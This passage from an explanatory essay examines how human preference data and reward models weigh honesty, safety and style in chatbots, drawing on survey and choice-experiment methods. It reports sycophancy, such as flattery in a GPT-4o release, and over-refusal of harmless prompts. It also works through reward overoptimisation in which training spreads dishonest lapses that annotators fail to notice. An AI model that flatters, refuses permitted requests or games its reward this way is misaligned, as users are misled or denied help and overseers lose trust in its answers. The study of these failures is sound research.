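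Abundance explains little of this. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured flattery, whereas ratings of equally candid answers would have shown no preference for or against it. The ratings were also not comparisons, since a user who likes a flattering answer usually sees no candid alternative. But OpenAI's checks before release do resemble the accuracy test that barely detects a model's indifference to honesty. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

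Obvious flattery has since become less common. Findeis and colleagues compared ten later models with GPT-4o on 500 ordinary prompts. On their scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users on their questions far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), and GPT-5 somewhat more (0.20). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was at most 0.03.

They also measured agreement with users who were factually wrong, and none of the ten models differed from GPT-4o by more than 0.02. This is weak reassurance, because ordinary prompts seldom contain a false belief to agree with, and the baseline, GPT-4o, belongs to the family of models that had the problem. Newer models have replaced all ten, but the conflict between pleasing people and being accurate probably remains. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes sycophancy as present in most models, and cites a 2025 experiment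 by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Too much weight on safety

Some early models trained on human preferences were too reluctant to answer, which suggests that annotators do not always undervalue safety. To collect the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked annotators to provoke the model into harmful answers and mark which of two answers was worse. This produced many pairs that differed in safety. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that annotators had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial questions.

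Other developers had similar trouble. XSTest is a 2023 collection of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). Llama 2 refused more than a third of the prompts outright. Meta had trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, so these refusals may reflect how it combined the two as much as what annotators chose.

Pairwise comparisons can give safety too much weight as well as too little. An annotator who sees only dangerous prompts rightly learns to prefer refusals. But a developer who trains on her choices learns little about what users lose when a model refuses a harmless request, because the dataset contains no such requests, even though most people's questions are harmless.

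Refusals are good answers to some prompts and bad answers to others, so an average can hide strong preferences in both directions. If refusing adds 2 points to an answer's score on dangerous prompts and subtracts 2 points on harmless ones, its average effect across an even mix of the two is zero. Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this in PRISM, where the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found something similar in HH-RLHF. They gave reward models extra information about each answer's length, toxicity and relevance to the prompt, and about whether it refused. This raised the models' ability to recognise the chosen answer from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the four features had only a weak effect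 by itself, and much of their influence came from combinations.

Even the preference for safety in HH-RLHF is modest on average. Movva and colleagues estimate that complying with a violent or illegal request rather than refusing lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. If two answers are otherwise alike, the refusal wins about 57% of the time. In Arena, where refusing carries a 31-point penalty, it wins about 34% of the time. A developer who mixed such pairs from both sources in equal numbers would find refusals winning 46% of the time and might conclude that people hardly care whether a model refuses these requests.

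People also disagree about how strict a chatbot should be. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that 11% of PRISM participants brought up guardrails in their descriptions. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant was frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. People who reject a refusal like that aren't undervaluing safety.

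Refusing too much seems to have become less of a problem on everyday questions. None of the ten later models that Findeis and colleagues tested refused noticeably more often than GPT-4o. However, the researchers had removed offensive prompts, where a difference is most likely to appear.

### What abundance explains

Abundance is the most convincing explanation for a low weight on a property when the compared answers hardly differ in it. The clearest case is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released for training reward models. Before annotation, the team removed prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content, profanity or stereotypes. This was sensible, but a low safety weight fitted to these data would reflect the filtering rather than how much annotators value safety.

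Movva and colleagues show that how a developer generates answers can have a similar effect without any filter. Annotators for PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, were both told to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed mainly in content. PRISM can therefore show how people feel about refusals, while Community Alignment is better suited to showing which recommendations they like.

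Weights from such data are also easy to misread. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Most prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. They might reject a safety warning in a cake recipe for the same reason, and a reward model trained on those choices could wrongly penalise safety warnings in answers about medicine.

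When honest answers are abundant, preference data can't show how much people value honesty, but that doesn't explain why people would prefer a wrong answer. The votes for harmful answers on Arena and the thumbs-up for flattery must have another cause, most obviously that users wanted those answers. Abundance also doesn't explain why people preferred confident answers that were wrong, because the answers they compared differed in accuracy.

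Missed errors are harder to tell apart from abundance, because both make a property look unimportant. Careful annotation doesn't always separate them. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check claims online, collected three to five judgements of each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept only the three that agreed most. Suppose four annotators don't check the invented dose and rate the friendly answer slightly better (1), while a fifth looks it up and rates that answer much worse (−3). The procedure keeps three of the identical judgements and discards the only one based on the facts, so the dataset records a unanimous preference for the answer with the wrong dose.

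To measure how much of the low weight on honesty is due to abundance, researchers would need pairs in which experts had checked every claim. They could then count how often exactly one answer contained a falsehood, and how often people chose the other one. If falsehoods were rare but people nearly always rejected them, abundance would be the main cause. None of these studies did this on a large scale. The check of 12 answers in PRISM suggests instead that errors were common and went unnoticed, but those answers came from 2023 models.

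## Designing comparisons that reveal the value of common properties

Developers can write pairs that contrast an honest answer with a false one instead of waiting for such pairs to occur by chance. They can also ask people how much a particular loss would matter, or teach annotators to judge differently. Each approach supplies something that ordinary comparisons lack but can introduce its own errors.

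### Levels below the present one

In a choice experiment, researchers decide which levels of each attribute people see, so they can include levels worse than what people have now. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, did so with 459 Dutch adults with diabetes. Pricking a finger is generally the most accurate way for them to measure their blood sugar. Some of the hypothetical devices in the survey matched that accuracy, while others could be off by 0.3 or 0.6 units. Accuracy and cost were the most important attributes. If every device had been as accurate as a fingerprick, accuracy could not have influenced any choice.

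Respondents chose between two devices, then said whether they would rather have the chosen device or the ordinary fingerprick test. A developer could similarly ask raters whether the better of two answers is as good as her chatbot's current answer. Without this question, if both answers are bad, she learns only which one is less bad.

AI developers can create similar variation with adversarial prompts, written to provoke lapses. A user might insist, for example, that a wrong dose is right. Anthropic collected its harmlessness data this way. The lapses are real model outputs, but the two answers usually differ in other ways too, and the prompts are unlike most people's questions.

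Editing gives a cleaner contrast. The developer copies the friendly painkiller answer and changes only the dose, making it wrong. The drawback is that an editor's errors may be more or less obvious than a model's.

Developers can also vary how serious a lapse is. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 prompts, nearly two thirds of them from the three middle levels, and had 100 people rate every one. The intended level of harm correlated at 0.59 with people's average ratings, so the two matched only in part. A developer who edits answers should likewise check that annotators see a "slightly wrong" dose as less serious than a "dangerously wrong" one.

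### What a thousand designed pairs add

In the earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs, honesty had a true weight of 4 and style a true weight of 1, and only 100 pairs contained a lapse in honesty. The developer now replaces 1,000 of the pairs that differ only in style with 1,000 pairs she designed.

| Pairs she adds | Standard error for honesty | Typical 95% interval for honesty | Standard error for style |
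|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 that differ only in honesty | 0.23 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 in which the false answer is also 3 units better in style | 0.10 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 0.024 |

Using pairs that differ only in honesty cuts the standard error of the honesty estimate by more than two thirds and leaves the style estimate almost as precise. It would take about 110,000 ordinary pairs to estimate honesty with the same precision.

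But annotators choose the honest answer in 98% of these pairs, so most of their choices are predictable and add little information. In the last row, the choice is harder because the false answer has better style. The honest answer leads by only 4 − 3 = 1 point, and 73% of annotators choose it. Matching the precision of these harder pairs would take about 560,000 ordinary pairs.

The developer can find the best handicap by starting with a small advantage in style and raising it until annotators begin to disagree. With these weights, they would split evenly at four units. This balance point is more trustworthy than the size of any majority, because general carelessness pulls every majority towards 50% without moving the balance point. However, if annotators overlook the dose more often than the style, the balance point moves and honesty looks less important, so the dose should be easy to check.

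Designed pairs can also test whether a reward model gives honesty the right weight. On 1,000 pairs that differ only in honesty, a model with the right weights would agree with annotators 98% of the time, while one that gave honesty no weight would agree 50% of the time. In the ordinary test set described earlier, the agreement rates of two such models differed by half a percentage point.

### Whether extra lapses distort the weights

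In the new dataset, 11% of pairs contain a lapse, up from 1%. As explained earlier, the extra lapses don't bias the estimated weight of honesty if the Bradley-Terry formula is right.

The standard correction for oversampling is to reweight the pairs, so that each counts in proportion to its ordinary frequency divided by its frequency in the dataset. Here each pair with a lapse would count as one eleventh of a pair. If the developer also penalises large weights, as in the earlier example, this correction would make the estimate of honesty's weight less accurate. The 1,100 pairs with a lapse give an estimate of 3.8, close to the true value of 4, but after reweighting they count as only 100 pairs and the estimate drops to 3.0.

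Reweighting is right when the developer wants an average over ordinary conditions. Suppose that one lapse in twenty is dangerous and costs 8 points, while the others are trivial and cost 1 point. The average lapse then costs

$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.35$$

If half of the designed lapses are dangerous, their average harm is 4.5 points, and reweighting brings it back to 1.35. That is a good estimate for a typical lapse but a very poor one for a dangerous lapse. If she can tell dangerous lapses from trivial ones, separate weights would be better.

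Reweighting can't undo the effect of frequent lapses on annotators. An annotator who sees a false dose in one pair out of nine has more reason to check than one who sees it in one pair out of a hundred, so her choices will be better informed than an ordinary user's. This helps in learning how much honesty matters, but makes it harder to predict which answers users will like.

### Swing weighting

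Instead of working out weights from choices, a developer can ask for them directly, as long as she names the range that each weight covers. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide updated in 2024, recommends swing weighting for this. Applied to chatbot answers, it would go as follows:

1. The developer fixes a worst and a best level for each property.
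2. The annotator imagines an answer at the worst level of everything and picks the one property she would most like to move to its best level. That move, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. She gives every other swing points relative to the top one, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.
4. The developer divides each number by the total.

| Property | Worst level | Best level | Points | Weight |
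|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Invents a dose | Every dose is right | 100 | 50% |
| Advice | Omits a needed warning | Includes it | 60 | 30% |
| Style | Dense and formal | Short and friendly | 40 | 20% |

A property's weight depends heavily on the choice of worst level. If a developer took the worst level of honesty from her chatbot's current answers, honesty would get a low weight, as safety does in the guide's example of a family choosing among equally safe cars. She would learn nothing about how much losing honesty would matter.

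The main weakness of swing weighting is that people spread their points too evenly. Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, gave 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium a choice experiment and a swing-weighting task about the same treatments. The attributes included the chance of surviving five years, which ranged from 10% to 40%, and hair loss, which ranged from complete to none. Survival accounted for about 60% of the total weight in the patients' choices but only about a third in their swing weights. Among the Italian patients, survival counted roughly eight times as much as hair loss in the choices and 2.4 times as much in the swing weights.

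The gap was even larger in the diabetes survey, where the most important attribute counted 14.9 times as much as the least important one in people's choices but only 1.4 times as much in their swing weights. Neither study can show which figures are right. Patients who find a choice difficult may look only at survival, which would exaggerate its weight. But in an older experiment, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer also found that people gave the most important attribute more weight when they made trade-offs than when they assigned swing weights.

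Veldwijk and colleagues suspect the problem is that patients could give every swing a high score. When they had 14 of the patients divide a fixed 100 points instead, the weights came closer to those from the choices, though the sample is too small to confirm this explanation.

The points in the table above have the same fault, and they look reasonable only because nobody has spelled out what they imply. If lapses in 40% of answers are 40% as bad as lapses in all of them, the annotator should be willing to accept an invented dose in up to 40% of answers in return for a friendlier style in every answer, but hardly anyone would agree to that.

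### Starting from an honest answer

Swing weighting also asks people to imagine an unnatural answer, one that is bad in every respect but one. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study about an invasive species, describes a method that avoids this. An expert chose realistic levels for four attributes, took one combination as the reference, and considered changes to one attribute at a time. To value each change, the expert compared sure outcomes with lotteries, and could answer with a range instead of a single number.

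A developer could use an honest chatbot as the reference and ask what would make up for a loss. For example:

*The doses in this chatbot's answers are always right. A new version would write every answer in a friendlier style, but one answer in 1,000 would contain an invented dose. Would you want the new version?*

Different people would see different numbers in place of 1,000. Suppose the friendlier style is worth 1 point per answer and an invented dose costs $L$ points. If there is one invented dose in $N$ answers, the new version is better when

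$$1 > \frac{L}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when } N > L$$

Suppose a new version improves the style of each answer by 1 point but sometimes invents a dose. Someone who subtracts 4 points for an invented dose would want the new version even if one answer in five contained one, while someone who subtracts 10,000 points would refuse it unless fewer than one answer in 10,000 did. Comparing two individual answers can't reveal a value that high, because no improvement in the style of one answer could make up for an invented dose. A small improvement spread over thousands of answers may make up for it.

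The developer could also ask how much cheaper a subscription would have to be to make up for losing a common property. This would measure willingness to accept a loss, whereas the annotators in the payment experiment stated only what they would pay for a gain.

These questions have the same weaknesses as other surveys about small risks. Many people might give the same answer for one lapse in 1,000 as for one in 10,000. Others would refuse however rare the lapses were, and the developer would have to ask them why.

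People seem able to compare the results of a whole system. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, rather than choose which of two patients should get a heart. Some comparisons included combinations of results that no current policy could achieve. A program chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person.

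The researchers then designed an allocation policy around the weights they had learned. It achieved 95% of the value of the best possible policy in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. But value was measured with those same weights, so these figures show that the answers can guide a policy, not that the weights are right. The method also assumes that the weight of each result stays the same however much of it there is, which may not be true of honesty. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because without one the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

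### Training annotators and rewording the question

A developer can also keep the same pairs and change how annotators judge them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, loses a point for every move, and gains points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People saw two short routes and said which they preferred. They could judge a route by the points it had earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. These standards conflict when, for instance, one route picks up a coin but heads away from the goal.

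The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other. Showing people each route's result on the chosen standard worked, with about 40 people per group. But a developer couldn't do this, because she would already need to know the values she was trying to learn.

Training people to apply a standard also worked, with 10 people per group. In a follow-up experiment, new groups of 10 had the same training and then judged a different game, but only the training in counting points carried over. The researchers suspect that judging decisions, the harder standard, had tired people out. In the original game, people trained to count points followed that standard more closely, but a program learned worse values from their choices than from those of untrained people.

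Rewording the question, tested with 9 or 10 people per group, had smaller effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards counting points, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards an unintended standard.

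Annotators might likewise think more about honesty if the question were "Which answer would you rather rely on?" But a new wording may not have the intended effect. In the game, the researchers could check choices against known values because they had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth. The same check isn't possible for honesty, because nobody knows its correct weight.

The effect of training annotators therefore depends on what they learn. Annotators who learn how to look up a dose notice more lapses but still decide for themselves how bad each one is. If they instead learn to put honesty before style, their choices will mostly reflect how the developer weighs those qualities.

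### Four types of response

Even a well-designed question can get an answer from someone who has no view. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with cases from PRISM in which the same person scored an identical exchange more than once on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Type | What the annotator does | Exchange | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | A greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
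| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

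The scores differed by at least 15 points in 44 cases. Of these, 57% were classified as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that only 2% of all human feedback is genuine.

PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

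They then examined what happens if a developer keeps only the more consistent half of the annotators. This half rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average. Their headline result is that filtering flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but this is probably too high. In the appendix, they simulated panels of five annotators. The verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. Only the 17 flips, or 11%, describe the effect of filtering, but the headline figure almost exactly matches the two counts combined, 28 of 150. Verdicts in PluriHarms are also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues had selected mostly borderline prompts.

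A more serious problem is how the filter measures consistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Suppose one annotator rates every question about self-harm at 90, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 10 to questions from worried parents. The filter would classify the first as consistent and the second as erratic, although the second may have thought harder about the questions.

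Filtering of this kind can therefore remove a sincere minority. If most annotators consider a whole topic harmful and a few distinguish between requests, dropping those few leaves a dataset with less disagreement than exists. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic group that was much more inconsistent than the others, so the filter wouldn't simply remove one group, but it would remove many of the more permissive annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid responses, and suggest giving doubtful ones less weight as a milder alternative. It is still unknown whether either method improves a reward model.

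Repeating some items is a fairer test, because it compares a person's judgements of the same thing. The researchers recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, each after at least 20 others. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeated pairs should be clear ones, because an annotator's choices on close pairs can differ even if her values never change. If she has a 73% chance of choosing the better-styled answer each time, her two choices will agree only 61% of the time. If she rejects a lapse 98% of the time, her choices should agree 96% of the time.

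People can also answer consistently but misunderstand the question, for instance by taking "honest" to mean "blunt". Economists therefore also test whether answers change when they should. For example, people should judge five invented doses to be worse than one, and fewer people should accept a friendlier chatbot as its lapses become more frequent.

### AI models as respondents

AI models can answer thousands of designed questions cheaply, so developers may be tempted to use them in place of annotators. Alexander and Kling tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the water-quality survey described earlier. They told each model to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy, and varied the policy (nine versions), the annual tax (ten levels from 20 to 3,000 dollars) and the household's income (three levels). Each model voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200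 votes.

The most basic test was whether support fell as the tax rose. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 votes on local and distant watersheds, even at $3,000 a year. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time, while support fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models in the study.

In nearly all comparisons, a greater improvement in quality was valued at least as much as a smaller one. Fewer comparisons passed the test of whether improving a larger area was worth at least as much as improving a smaller area inside it. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaner water across a whole region less than cleaner water in the local watershed alone. The two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored. Human respondents did less well, as they would pay no more for cleaner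 water across the region than in their own watershed.

But the newest models' values differed greatly from people's. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values were about four times as high as people's on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were about six times as high. Both models' values also rose much faster with income than people's usually do. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass their tests with a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places. Passing the tests therefore shows that a model's answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are correct.

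The models exaggerated some values more than others, which changed their relative weights, so a developer couldn't correct them by dividing by a single factor. Across the nine policies, Claude Sonnet 5's values were between 2.8 and 5.6 times the human ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were between 3.6 and 8.4 times. People would pay 2.3 times as much to bring their own watershed to the second-best level of quality as to the third-best, while Claude Sonnet 5 would recommend paying only 1.5 times as much. An AI judge could likewise be consistent about honesty and style and still trade one for the other at a rate that few people would accept.

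The wording of the question also strongly affected some models. In a test that asked four older models to name the highest acceptable tax, letting them reason first multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Developers can still use AI models to draft edited answers and to find confusing questions before people see them. To use the models' judgements as data, a developer would need people to answer a sample of the same designed pairs. The sample would need enough lapses in honesty to compare the weight that people and models give to honesty separately from the weight they give to style.

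## What training does with a misweighted property, and what a minimum standard changes

A wrong weight in a reward model does no harm until a developer uses the model to train a chatbot. Even a slight error in the weight of honesty can then have a large effect.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers contains an exaggeration. It makes the answer 1 point more appealing but costs 1.1 points in honesty, so with the right weights the answer scores 0.1 points less than a plain one. If the developer puts the cost at 0.9 points instead, the answer scores 0.1 points more. Training multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its lead in score and $\lambda$ the penalty for leaving the starting model. After training, these shares of answers contain an exaggeration:

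| Strength of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Right cost (1.1) | Cost slightly too low (0.9) | Honesty ignored (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.27% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 0.0007% | 13% | Nearly 100% |

In the first row, exaggerations stay rare even if the developer ignores honesty, because the penalty keeps the chatbot close to a starting model that seldom exaggerated. But the penalty also holds back good changes. A developer who wants a much friendlier chatbot has to weaken the penalty, and then a small error can determine whether exaggerations disappear or spread.

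*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a theoretical result that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still lead to a chatbot far worse than the best one. This can happen because training produces answers unlike those the annotators judged.

Users would not lose much in this example, though. If every exaggeration subtracts 1.1 points and adds 1 point of appeal, a chatbot that always exaggerates is only 0.1 points per answer worse than one that never does. The loss is large only if honesty becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer.

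### When an omitted property runs out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a person who has a robot act for her but can tell it about only some of the properties she values. The properties compete for a limited resource, so beyond some point the robot can improve one only by reducing another. In their example, a website ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement quality, and leaves out diversity and community well-being, which are harder to measure. All four depend on users' limited attention. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began.

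A similar example with two properties shows why. Suppose honesty $h$ and style $s$ compete for space in a chatbot's answers, so that $h + s = 2$, and the value to the user is $\ln h + \ln s$. The reward covers only style, so training keeps shifting space from honesty to style:

| Style | Honesty | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |
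| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.92 |

Training helps at first because style is scarcer than honesty. After the second row, it does harm, which grows quickly. Between the last two rows, style improves by about 5% while honesty falls by 90%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed reward that omits a property will eventually push total value below any given level, if two conditions hold. Moving any property far enough up or down must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the omitted property must be able to fall low enough to bring total value below that level. This happens because, even in the highest-reward state that the person finds acceptable, the robot can still take a little from the omitted property and give it to a rewarded one. That raises the reward, so the state with the highest reward overall must be one the person finds unacceptable.

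If honesty could not fall below 0.5 in the example, training would end in the third row, where the user is no worse off than at the start. The first condition is harder to establish for chatbots. Flattery and false confidence compete with honesty, but bold type does not, so a developer can reward bold type without this kind of loss.

The theorem covers properties that the reward leaves out, but honesty usually has some weight. How much a wrong weight matters depends on the shape of the reward. If the developer gives honesty half its true weight but uses the correct logarithmic form, so that the reward is $0.5 \ln h + \ln s$, training stops at an honesty of 0.67 and the user's value is −0.12, a small loss. But if the reward is the weighted sum $wh + s$, any $w$ below 1 makes it worthwhile to give all the space to style, so a weight of 0.99 does as much damage as a weight of zero.

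*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that economists know this problem from employment. An employer who pays for results she can measure may get less of the results she can't.

### Whether scarcity restores the weight

An economist might reply that the problem corrects itself. When water runs short its price rises, and when a chatbot starts to invent doses, new comparisons will contain more invented doses. If lapses occur independently in a share $q$ of answers, exactly one answer contains a lapse in a share $2q(1-q)$ of pairs. With honesty's true weight at 4, 10,000 new pairs would give:

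| Answers with a lapse | Pairs that differ in honesty | Standard error for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 200 | 0.53 |

The first row is the earlier dataset with 100 lapses. As lapses spread, the developer learns more precisely how much they matter, and annotators have more reason to check for them. This is a good reply as long as the developer collects new comparisons in time. In the last row, nearly all answers contain a lapse, so most pairs again show no difference in honesty.

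Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer theoretical support. In a version of their model, the person can change the reward at regular intervals, each time rewarding the properties that give her the most value for the resources they use. In the two-property example, she would reward style until it reached 1 and then stop, which gives the best possible result. But she must be able to see what the robot has done and change the reward before it has gone too far, and the robot must not obstruct her or waste resources. If the robot might waste resources, the best she can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off immediately.

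*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated feedback with a small open model. A large reward model stood in for the annotators, so the researchers could measure the true score of every answer. After one round of feedback and training, the true score fell below zero once the model had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at that distance. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a small gap between the learned and true scores remained.

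Training worked best when the researchers kept the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the original model each time. When they instead continued from the latest model, it did not recover from earlier overtraining. These results support the economist's reply, but the simulated annotator could not overlook anything, because its own scores served as the ground truth.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) is less optimistic. Training favours answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then become its new training data. The paper shows that retraining can reinforce the original errors, especially when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value. It proposes lowering the score of answers that the reward model seems to overrate.

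They tried this with a small Llama model and had an AI judge compare its answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions with those of a model given ordinary repeated training. Leaving out ties, the corrected model won 63% of the time when the correction used the true preferences, which in this test came from another AI model, and 55% when the correction had to estimate the errors. Much of the benefit therefore came from information a developer would not have.

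Repeated rounds can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that a model may swing back and forth or settle on extreme choices if each update is large and most comparisons come from its own latest answers. They also identify settings that keep it stable. If a model gave almost the same answer every time, annotators would have little to compare.

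### Hidden and irreversible lapses

More comparisons can't correct for lapses in honesty that annotators never notice. Suppose 1 in 200 answers contains a lapse they always notice, and another 1 in 200 contains a lapse they never notice. Either kind makes an answer 1 point more appealing. Since honesty has a weight of 4, the reward model scores an answer with a noticed lapse 3 points below an honest answer, but scores an answer with an unnoticed lapse 1 point above it.

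With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a round of training reduces visible lapses from 0.5% of answers to 0.001% but raises hidden ones from 0.5% to 3.6%. If the next round starts from this chatbot, hidden lapses rise to 22%, and after a third round they reach 67%. The annotators see many answers with hidden lapses but prefer those answers every time. Restarting from the original model in each round, as in Wolf and colleagues' best method, would keep hidden lapses at 3.6%.

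Visible lapses can still do lasting harm if they appear only after release. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the flattery was easy to see, but withdrawing a model doesn't help a patient who has already taken a wrong dose on its advice. A developer can avoid some of this harm by collecting new comparisons before each release. But she would have to know which questions to ask, and a lapse that occurs once in 100,000 answers will probably not appear in 10,000 pairs.

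### A reward that falls faster below a threshold

A developer can design the reward so that shortages count more from the start, rather than waiting for lapses to become common. This is one way to create a floor, a minimum level of a property. Below that level, gains in other properties offset much less of the shortfall, or none of it. Maura Rivero (2025) explains in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI* that a floor is needed because, when a developer averages separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and factuality, small gains on some can cancel out a critically low score on another.

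His solution borrows from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods whose extra units add less and less value, like the household's water. Someone who already has an unlimited amount gains nothing from more, while for someone who has none, the first unit is worth an enormous amount. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply this formula to a score $r$ before adding it to the others:

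$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2ex] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $\beta$ is the penalty for falling below it, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly gains above it lose value. When $\gamma$ is 1, the top line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. With $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a harmlessness score of −3 becomes −6, while +3 becomes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

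Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the scores gives each answer a total of 1. If the developer first transforms the harmlessness scores, turning −3 into −6 and 0.5 into 0.41, the first answer's total falls to −2 and the second's to 0.91.

This is a soft floor, since 6 extra points of helpfulness would still make up for a harmlessness score of −3. It also departs from the last Inada condition, because below the threshold each lost point of harmlessness can be offset by the same 2 points of helpfulness, however bad the answer already is.

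### The Gemma experiment

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged which answers were better. They also tested versions without the extra penalty or without the diminishing gains. The win rates leave out ties:

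| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty ($\beta = 1$) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No diminishing gains ($\gamma = 0$) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The full transformation made the model more harmless without making it less helpful. But its answer was judged more harmless in only about 34% of all comparisons and less harmless in about 11%, because the rest were ties. The judge's instructions gave a tie as the sample verdict, which may have led to more ties.

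Without the extra penalty, the model often dodged questions. This is odd, because a weaker penalty for harmful answers should give a model less reason to dodge. The researchers acknowledge that results are sensitive to the settings, so this version may have trained badly.

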